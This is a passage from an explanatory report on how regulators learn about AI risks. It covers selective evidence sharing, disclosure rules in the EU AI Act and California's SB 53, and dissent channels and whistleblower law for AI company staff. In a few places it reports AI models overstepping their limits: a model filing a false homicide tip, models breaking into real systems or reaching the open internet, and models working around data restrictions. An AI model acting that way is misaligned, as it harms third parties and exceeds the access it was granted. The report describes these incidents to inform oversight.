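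Roytburg and Miller argue that the division has already affected government advice, with reports on AI safety neglecting bias and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics neglecting long-term catastrophe. They don't test whether this led anyone to overlook a danger, and none of these studies measures missed risks. To measure them, researchers would need to start with harms that later became undeniable, then find out which community first had evidence of each, whether the other community knew, and when the evidence reached someone who could act. They would also need to count each community's false alarms.

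## What regulators miss when companies choose the evidence

Safety and ethics researchers can study a new AI model only with the access they can get, and the company that built it usually knows far more. Regulators are in the same position, so they learn much of what they know about a model's dangers from the company that wants to sell it. That company can mislead them without lying through selective sharing, which means passing on only the true findings that favour one conclusion.

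### Twenty true studies

Suppose 20 teams each test whether a new model helps amateurs break into computer networks. It does, but the studies are small, so twelve point to a hazard and eight do not. Each result changes the odds of a hazard by a factor of 1.5, up or down. A regulator who hears about all 20 multiplies the odds by

1.5^(12 − 8) ≈ 5.1

If she hears only about the eight reassuring studies, she multiplies them by

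1.5^(−8) ≈ 0.04

If the regulator initially thought a hazard was 50% likely, she ends up thinking it is 84% likely in the first case and 4% likely in the second, even though every study was honest.

Independent contacts help a regulator, but she needs a lot of them. In the table, the company always forwards the eight reassuring studies, the regulator's own contacts tell her about a typical mix of studies, and she counts each study once.

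| Studies she hears about independently | Of these, pointing to a hazard | Odds multiplied by | Her final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.44 | 31% |
| 15 | 9 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 12 | 5.1 | 84% |

It would be much easier for the regulator to find out how many studies there were. If she had received eight studies and knew that there were 20, and that the company would have forwarded every reassuring one, she could work out that the other 12 pointed to a hazard. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance partly for this reason, and AI companies could register their tests too.

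### The propagandist model

In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to answer the research linking smoking to cancer with research of their own choosing. The committee they created sent a pamphlet of favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, turned this strategy into a simulation by adding two kinds of agent to the bandit model:

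- *Policymakers* run no tests. Each hears from some of the scientists and starts out doubting that option B is better, though it is.
- A *propagandist* sees every scientist's results and forwards to all the policymakers only those that favour option A.

The scientists share results with each other as before, and the propagandist never interferes with them. Under many settings, all the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policymakers were only slightly behind the scientists.

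Policymakers were harder to fool when they heard from more scientists and when each study was larger. As a rough calculation, suppose 20 scientists all test option B, which succeeds 55% of the time, and each runs ten trials a round. Each scientist gets, on average, one more success than failure. But about 26% of the studies have more failures than successes, and the propagandist forwards all of them. Those studies together contain about 16 more failures than successes each round, so a policymaker has to hear directly from at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth on average. If she hears from ten, her odds on B fall by about two-thirds in a typical round.

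If each scientist runs 100 trials instead, the average study has ten more successes than failures, and only about 13% of studies are misleading. The propagandist's material still amounts to about 16 extra failures a round, so hearing from two scientists is enough to outweigh it on average.

The propagandist is powerful partly because a policymaker may receive the same bad result from both the scientist and the propagandist, and count it twice. If she counted each result once, nine of the 20 scientists would be enough in the ten-trial example. Weatherall and colleagues also ran their simulations without double counting and found the propagandist weaker but still effective.

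If policymakers still hear from the same few people, adding more scientists may not protect them, because it mainly gives the propagandist more misleading results to forward. Slow agreement among scientists can also do harm, because when the propagandist is winning, each extra round of debate moves policymakers further from the truth. In that case, policymakers do better if the scientists are all connected to one another and agree quickly. Sparse networks, which sometimes help scientists find the truth, can therefore make it harder for policymakers to learn it.

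The propagandist can also run new studies and publish only the useful ones. With enough money for 50 trials, a single large study has about a 20% chance of favouring the wrong option. If the propagandist splits the money into 50 studies of one trial each, about 22 will favour the wrong option, and policymakers will hear only about those. No real regulator would accept a study with one trial, but a company could run many short tests of a safeguard and report only the ones it passed. But forwarding other people's results is often the better strategy, because it costs less and looks more independent.

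Balanced reporting can have a milder version of the same effect, even when nobody wants to mislead. American broadcasters had to present controversial subjects in a balanced way from 1949 to 1987. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side every round, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. A parliamentary hearing that invites one reassuring expert and one worried expert may slow policymakers in the same way when most of the evidence supports one side.

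The simulated policymakers are easier to mislead than real ones because they don't take into account that all the propagandist's evidence points the same way. Weatherall and colleagues also accept that a model can't show what happened with tobacco, where habit and political donations helped delay regulation too. Like the bandit model, theirs leaves out recorded failures that can settle a question at once.

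They recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine small studies before publishing them. AI testing teams could do this with estimates of how often a safeguard fails, though not with flaws they can demonstrate.

### Paying for the convenient method

A company can shape the evidence by funding more of the research that suits it, even if it hides nothing. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so doctors hoped that suppressing it would save lives. In 1979, the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown warned that the drugs might make some patients worse. His group judged a drug by whether patients survived, which took years, while others, including Joel Morganroth, judged it by whether the heartbeat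 became regular, which took days or weeks.

Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him. Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, lost his industry contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects. The quick measure became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had by then killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

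A company can bias research by funding researchers whose methods already favour its product, which Holman and Bruner call industrial selection. They simulated 20 researchers who sincerely want the truth but use different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look better than it is. The researchers the company funds run more trials, and new researchers most often learn their methods from productive ones. With the largest grants, a researcher runs 175 trials a round instead of 75, and so becomes 2.3 times as likely to train a newcomer. The funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, even though it changed nobody's judgment.

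Independent funding made matters worse when the funder rewarded the most productive researchers, because the company had helped make them productive. It helped when the funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. Holman and Bruner admit that this rule would be unpopular, since it disregards good work.

Industrial selection works only if researchers use different methods, because otherwise the company can't favour some methods over others. This complicates the earlier case for variety but does not overturn it, since a single shared method could be the wrong one. In AI, a company might give grants and early access to academics who run quick automated tests, and none to those who want to follow users for a year. Even if every paper were honest, regulators might learn little about harms that take months to appear. Keeping people with financial ties off an official panel would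 not solve this, because by then researchers without such ties might also treat the quick tests as standard.

### When outsiders hear everything

The way scientists are connected can affect what outsiders believe, even when nobody filters the evidence. In *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake of Uncertain Science*, Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025) simulated 20 scientists and 20 citizens. The citizens hear every result but run no tests, and they all start out favouring the worse theory.

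When people ignored who had produced a result, close connections among the scientists made the scientists more likely to learn the truth but the citizens less likely to. In the extreme case, where scientists had no contact with each other, fewer than half of them ended up favouring the better theory, because anyone who got unlucky results gave up testing it and never heard about the others' better ones. But other scientists kept testing it, and the citizens, who heard from all of them, nearly always reached the right answer. A regulator in that community would have got the right answer by pooling the scientists' results, but not by asking which theory most of them favoured.

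The pattern changed when people discounted evidence from those who disagreed with them, as in the model of the Lyme disease dispute. The citizens then did best when the scientists were moderately connected. Ferrari and colleagues measured connection with the clustering coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a scientist's contacts are in contact with each other. The best networks scored about 0.6. Even so, more than half of the citizens became convinced in only a few networks, and when the distrust was twice as strong, only about a quarter became convinced even in the best networks.

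The figure of 0.6 comes from one set of assumptions, in which scientists give up easily and citizens never talk to each other, so it is not a basis for deciding how to organise a real field. No regulator hears every result either, least of all about AI.

### What AI companies have to disclose

Two laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, limit companies' control over what regulators hear. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The table gives both laws' main rules for the most advanced models, as legislators passed them.

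| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Companies must test their models and give the AI Office the results if it asks | Large companies must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model |
| Incidents | Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay | Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
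| Outside evaluators | The AI Office can appoint experts and demand access to a model | Companies must say how far outside evaluators took part, but need not use any |
| Models used only inside the company | The duties mainly concern models on the European market | Large companies must regularly send the state a summary of the risks they have assessed |

Under both laws, the company still designs most of the tests and writes the first account of the results. SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law didn't cover the break-in by OpenAI's model described earlier.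 Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, who wrote both, called the veto a mistake. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53 before it passed.

The rules are still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting for advanced models, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares with California's.

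A lot of useful disclosure remains voluntary. Outside evaluators generally see what their agreement with the company allows, as with the teams that now work inside OpenAI for a few weeks or months. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic chose one incident and published its transcript so that others could build on the company's analysis. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an Anthropic model that only the company's staff will use and that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of its most powerful models. Outsiders can discuss that model because Anthropic described it in a public report under its own safety policy.

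### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

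Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police complained that the company had taken months to inform them, Landymore reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). They had the tip in their records all along but had no way of knowing that an AI model had written it.

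Anthropic's staff either saw the tip in July and were slow to pass on a warning, or did not notice it until October. In both cases, other police forces had no reason for 81 days to check their own websites for similar messages. A rule with a 15-day deadline would help only if the 15 days began early enough and the rule covered such cases. Neither law's definition of an incident seems to cover a false tip that hurt nobody.

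Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. The report describes models submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions on data, among other behaviours. Anthropic had already notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It left the organisations' names out of the report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders will find it hard to check the company's judgment that the cases had minimal impact.

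### Whether to wait for strong evidence

If the evidence about AI is incomplete, regulators might wait for more. Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, the earlier and broader bill. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to first establish the marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors want a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

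These critics have a point, because campaigners can filter evidence too. If only eight of the 20 studies in the earlier example had pointed to a hazard, a campaign group would have raised the regulator's estimate from 50% to 96% by forwarding just those eight. She might then needlessly ban a useful product.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025) reply that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many have received money from the companies that regulation would affect. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth.

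Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a company may do with an AI system, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how the company works, for example by requiring it to document risks, much as food companies must print nutrition labels. Weak evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of them fully in place and the United States had one at the federal level.

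Companies may object that the paperwork is a burden and will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. They add that if the information later persuades lawmakers to go further, that is how evidence-based policy should work. The first answer is weaker than the second, because a promise that a company can drop is less of a burden than a legal duty.

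The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and his co-authors reserve their high standard for highly committal policies, which most reporting duties are not. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but a year later signed SB 53, which consists mainly of process rules. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence should justify a ban or a delay. Disclosure can't settle that, because the answer also depends on how people weigh lost benefits against possible harm.

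Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani's group for not listing five members' business ties in its article. The group should have disclosed those ties, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

A more serious problem is that disclosure rules can discourage companies from looking for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against putting dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers can use the documents in court. A company that has to hand over every alarming result has a similar reason not to run tests that might produce one. Disclosure therefore works best alongside a duty to test, which the AI Act includes.

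### Why companies still need a hearing

A regulator who ignored everything companies said would lose most of the evidence. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records of its models' activity to find the four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No outsider could have run that search without the company's help. Some industry scientists also resent the suspicion of their work. Holman and Bruner quote three who point out that they trained at the same universities, and often in the same laboratories, as academic and government researchers.

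Unlike the propagandist in the model, companies sometimes volunteer bad news. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report in which Anthropic corrected its previous report and disclosed that it had run the chats without those filters. The risk report also described a separate failure in which contractors had used models without permission for several weeks. Anthropic learned about that failure from an outside tip, so even a company that searches its own records needs information from other people.

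A regulator should hear from the company but not let it alone decide what counts as evidence. She could require the company to list all planned tests before they begin, then ask for every result, including those from abandoned tests. She could also check a random sample of records, which would work well for common behaviour but badly for rare incidents. If the four models' actions appeared in ten of the 481 million transcripts, a random sample of a million would have about a 2% chance of including at least one. For rare dangers, she would do better to tell the company what to search for and have an independent expert check how it searched. None of this would reveal a test that the company had left off its list, and often only the company's employees know about such a test.

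## How dissent channels work

A dissent channel is a formal route for taking a disagreement past your own managers to people with power to act. For example, an employee may know that her company left a bad test result out of its report to a regulator. She can tell her manager, but the manager may be the person who left it out. In the invented company, Ada could use a dissent channel to send her finding of 12 failures in 40 conversations straight to the board after Chloe summarised them as "minor issues in extended use".

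Dissent channels differ from several similar arrangements. A misconduct hotline takes reports of broken rules, but a dissenter's concern may not involve one. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's plan and may not actually disagree with it. A red team attacks a system or plan to find its weaknesses, but a manager can still leave its findings out of a summary. A public whistleblower goes to the press, and organisations set up dissent channels partly to make that unnecessary.

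### Why people stay silent

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Loyalty keeps people from leaving and gives complaints time to work. The people who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. A safety researcher who resigns in protest may make a strong impression once, but she loses access to later test results.

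Many people neither leave nor complain. When Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, 85% recalled feeling unable to raise a concern with a boss at least once. Many feared being seen as troublemakers, and about a quarter thought speaking up would do no good. In an earlier paper on "organisational silence", Morrison and Milliken traced such beliefs partly to managers who dislike bad news and assume they know best.

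Fear of reprisal and doubt that a report will help combine to keep people quiet. Suppose Ada values stopping a dangerous release at 100 points and thinks a report has a 10% chance of stopping it, so reporting is worth 10 points to her. She also sees a 5% chance of a reprisal that would set her back 40 points, an expected loss of 2. She reports because the expected gain is larger. If she thought the chance of success was only 1%, reporting would be worth 1 point, less than the expected loss, and she would keep quiet. A company can therefore silence people without threatening anyone, by never acting on what they report.

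People also wait for others to speak. In a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a similar problem as the volunteer's dilemma. If N people know about a danger, one report is enough, and reporting is worth b to each of them and costs the reporter c, each is indifferent between speaking and waiting when the chance that all the others stay silent is c/b. It follows that

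chance that nobody reports = (c / b)^(N / (N − 1))

With Ada's figures of 10 and 2, someone who is the only person to know about a danger will always report it. If two people know, there is a 4% chance that neither reports it. If ten people know, each has only a 16% chance of reporting it, and there is a 17% chance that nobody does. Halving the burden of reporting would lower that 17% to about 8%. A company could also make one named person responsible for reporting each kind of danger, so that nobody can assume someone else has done it.

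### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1970 a group of American diplomats wrote to the Secretary of State to condemn President Nixon's invasion of Cambodia. Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that the State Department fire them. The department did not fire them, and in February 1971 it gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023).

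The State Department's first detailed instructions on dissent, from November 1971, did not require anyone to act on a dissenting message. The chair of the Open Forum, an internal discussion group, objected, and in April 1972 the department formally created the Dissent Channel, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel* from AFSA, the diplomats' professional association. The Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's strategy office, has been responsible for acting on the messages ever since.

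The State Department's rules, *Dissent Channel* (1998), let all employees who were US citizens use the channel to dissent on substantive questions of policy. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the Policy Planning Staff generally sends each message to the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs and the chair of the Open Forum, though the dissenter can ask for a longer or shorter list of recipients. The staff has two working days to acknowledge the message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply. The department's inspector general investigates reports of improper use.

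The protection for dissenters is less certain. According to *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report by the watchdog group POGO, whistleblower laws do not always cover disagreements about policy. The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints told POGO that it was "untested" whether those laws would protect someone for using a dissent channel. Politicians have also shown displeasure with dissenters. In 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, sent a dissent objecting to American silence about mass killings in East Pakistan, and soon lost his post. When about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his press secretary told them to "get with the program" or leave.

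The best-known recent message came from the embassy in Kabul on 13 July 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan. In it, 23 staff warned of rapid Taliban gains and a collapse of the Afghan forces, the Wall Street Journal reported that August. They urged the State Department to register Afghans who had worked with the United States and to begin evacuation flights by 1 August. The White House announced evacuation flights on 14 July, and the first landed in the United States on 30 July. But only about 2,000 Afghans had left on these flights when Kabul fell on 15 August, and a chaotic airlift of more than 120,000 people followed.

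Secretary of State Antony Blinken later testified that he had read the cable and replied to it. He said that it had not predicted a collapse before the Americans left, and that some of its recommendations were already under way. The warning therefore reached him, but whether he discounted it is harder to judge, because that depends on how many more people the department could have flown out if he had given it more weight. The case also shows that the channel's deadlines can be too long for an urgent warning. Thirty working days after 13 July was 24 August, so a reply that met even the shorter deadline could have arrived nine days after Kabul fell.

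Nobody can say how often the channel changes policy, because the department keeps the messages confidential. Outsiders hear about dissents that somebody leaks or that precede a disaster, but they may never learn of one that quietly succeeds. People have doubted the channel's influence for almost as long as it has existed. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) argues that the Nixon administration oversold it to the public as a way for ordinary diplomats to influence foreign policy.

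### The nuclear regulator's process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has more technical dissent channels. Staff who disagree with a draft can use its non-concurrence process. Staff and contractors who disagree with a position the agency has already adopted can file a differing professional opinion, according to the NRC.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee sets out a differing professional opinion in writing. A panel reviews it, a senior manager makes the decision, and the employee can appeal. A directive from the NRC (2023) allowed deputy heads of offices and regions to make these decisions, and staff could still go separately to the inspector general or to Congress. The aims of an older directive, the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (1997), included protection from "retaliation in any form" and recognition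 for people whose dissent had contributed significantly to the agency's work. Such recognition is a useful signal to colleagues deciding whether to speak up.

The agency changed its deadlines in March 2026, as described in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

| | Earlier time | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a draft | 59 business days | 11–15 business days |
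| Disagreement with an adopted position | 135 business days (a goal the agency did not always meet) | 11–21 business days |

Reviewers now work on a case full-time instead of fitting it around their normal duties. Before they start, the agency checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue and uses a screening tool to rank the issue's importance for safety. The new process took an average of 7.5 business days in two trials, both involving drafts.

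Congress and the White House had both pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to be more efficient. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) also recommended matching the response to how much a dispute matters for safety, so that dissent doesn't take up disproportionate resources. Mike King, who runs the NRC's operations, told Nuclear News that staff use the dissent process about ten times a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions, and that many of the disputes matter little for safety.

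A reply within four weeks is much more useful than one after six months, because it can arrive before a decision takes effect. The screening is riskier, because someone has to judge how serious a concern is before anyone has studied it, and the dissenter may be arguing that the agency has underestimated the danger. Two trials are too few to show whether faster reviews are equally thorough.

Michael Peck, an inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used both routes. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on recently studied faults nearby. The NRC reviewed his case, rejected it in 2014 and later published the file. The plant kept running, and the agency may have been right to allow it. Either way, the process gave Peck a reasoned answer and let outside experts read both sides.

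### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

An organisation could try to avoid the awkwardness of real dissent by appointing somebody to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared real and appointed dissent in experiments. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Participants learned that two other group members agreed with them that it should be low. A third either agreed too or argued for high compensation.

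Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. Both groups received the same preprogrammed arguments, so any difference had to come from what they believed about the dissenter. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly prompted them to think of more support for the view they already held, while the sincere dissenter encouraged them to consider other possibilities.

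A devil's advocate seems to do worse than a sincere dissenter even when people know what he really thinks. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One was known to believe the position he was arguing, one was known to believe the opposite, and one kept his real opinion to himself. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, as measured by the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced.

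In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a majority's power comes from being unanimous, so even a dissenter who is wrong can free others to think for themselves. But the experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether groups made correct decisions more often. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey came closer to testing decisions in 2002, when they found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their first choice.

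An appointed critic can still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than when they relied on one expert's plan. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups to compare devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two opposing plans. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

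If Ada already disagrees with the release, Farid will probably learn more by hearing her than by asking Elif to pretend to disagree. If everyone truly agrees, he has no sincere dissenter to hear from, and the best substitute is a devil's advocate or an outside tester.

### What AI companies promise their staff

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns, and argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*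 (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). That October it became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The current version (OpenAI, 2026) covers contractors as well as employees and has a separate route for AI safety concerns, including those about conduct that breaks no rule.

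OpenAI asks people to raise concerns in normal discussions if they can, but they can take a concern to the Compliance team at any time, anonymously if they wish. Compliance reviews it with specialists. It may then refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the appropriate people have already considered it. Staff can also go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

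The review's stated purpose is to determine whether the right people are deciding with enough information, so it can help when somebody failed to pass on a warning. If Farid had read Ada's full results and released the model anyway, Compliance could reasonably close the case. OpenAI tells staff that if a decision was well intentioned, well reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That standard is fair, since no company can let every employee veto a release, but it offers little help when a leader believes a warning and overrules it.

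AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, calls the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. It also notes that the policy mentions no appeal process or regular reporting on how well the system performs, though OpenAI may do more than it has written down. AIWI welcomes the new deadlines, a target of two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days for an update. But OpenAI lists these deadlines under reports of misconduct, and for safety concerns it promises only to give notice when the review is over.

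Anthropic's first published policy was narrower. According to AIWI, it covered suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic said that other, unpublished policies dealt with other misconduct. If Ada worked there and the problem she discovered broke no commitment in the scaling policy, she would have needed another way to report it. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

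As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies for internal dissent channels. An unpublished policy may have equally good terms, but outsiders can't check it and employees may not know what it promises. *Call on AI Companies*, an open appeal for companies to publish these policies, draws on interviews with current and former staff and reports that many of them don't know about, understand or trust their company's internal channels.

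### What the law protects

The table compares the main rules for people who want to report a danger at an AI company. The American bill had not become law when Sayidali and colleagues described it in August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill in the US Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only for breaches of law | Employees, contractors, shareholders, managers and others connected through work | Employees; a version proposed for the annual defence bill adds contractors |
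| What | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of law | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of law, and "substantial and specific" dangers even if legal |
| To whom | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the matter | The company or a public authority; the press only in limited circumstances | The company or the government |

SB 53 has the most detailed rules for an internal channel. According to the text published by FindLaw, it requires large developers to let covered staff report anonymously, send the person who made a report monthly updates on the company's response, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't receive that report. AIWI found no explicit commitment to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports in OpenAI's policy, though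 the company may provide both in practice.

SB 53's protection is much narrower than its procedures. The law counts only certain kinds of danger, and only those that meet its high threshold for a catastrophic risk (see the previous section). Suppose Ada's job includes managing severe risks, and she reasonably believes that her company's model could help someone make a biological weapon that would kill thousands. The law protects her if she tells the attorney general. If the model instead encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves, one at a time, she may have no protection unless the company has broken a law. In New York, a significant danger to one person can be enough for protection, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

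LawAI also points out that an employee may use the anonymous channel if she acts in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with an honest but weakly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and have no protection if her name came out. Early warnings are often weakly supported, as Ada's was when she had seen only one strange answer.

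SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group the law covers. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The threat of a lawsuit may matter more, because if an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

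A protected warning may still achieve little. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when the reported danger breaks no law. The office's staff must also be able to understand a technical report, and the office has announced that it will hire an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*.

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and a secure inbox lets the Office ask them questions without learning who they are, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Legal protection for these reports was to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Under the EU's whistleblower directive, employers must acknowledge a report within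 seven days and give feedback within three months. These rules protect reports of illegal conduct, which may include ignoring a danger, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

The American bill would most directly protect employees who raise concerns about dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the defence bill. Courts have decades of experience with its "substantial and specific" standard, which already protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but think it has gaps. They are not neutral, because Koch leads AIWI, but they are right that an employee who sees a grave danger should not have to find a law it breaks before she can safely warn the government.

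### What makes a channel useful

A dissent channel has to bypass the manager, because the manager may be the obstacle. But a new channel can easily create another obstacle. If a compliance officer summarises every concern for the board, that officer has the same power over Ada's warning that Chloe had. The State Department avoids this by sending senior officials the dissenter's own message. A company could let Ada write one page that nobody else may edit.

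Someone must also have a duty to reply, with reasons, by a set date before the decision. A reasoned reply counters the belief that speaking up is pointless and forces someone to engage with the evidence. If Farid had been required to explain in writing why he thought Ada's 12 failures were a mistake, he might have noticed that Bram and Chloe had never tried long conversations. A deadline of 30 working days is too late for a model due out in three weeks. The NRC's new targets are much closer to what an AI company would need.

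The board should see a record, written before the release, of every concern and every reply. It needs this record to notice when an executive has overruled a warning, and to check any later claim that the executive never believed the warning.

Finally, protection has to extend to concerns about lawful conduct, because new dangers often appear before anyone has written a law against them. It should also cover people who report only inside the company. The Supreme Court has ruled that a major US financial whistleblower law does not protect employees who never told the securities regulator. Yet internal reporting isn't safe. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. That figure doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than going outside, since most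 people probably try the internal route first. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist writes that almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with did.

### False alarms, leaks and empty rituals

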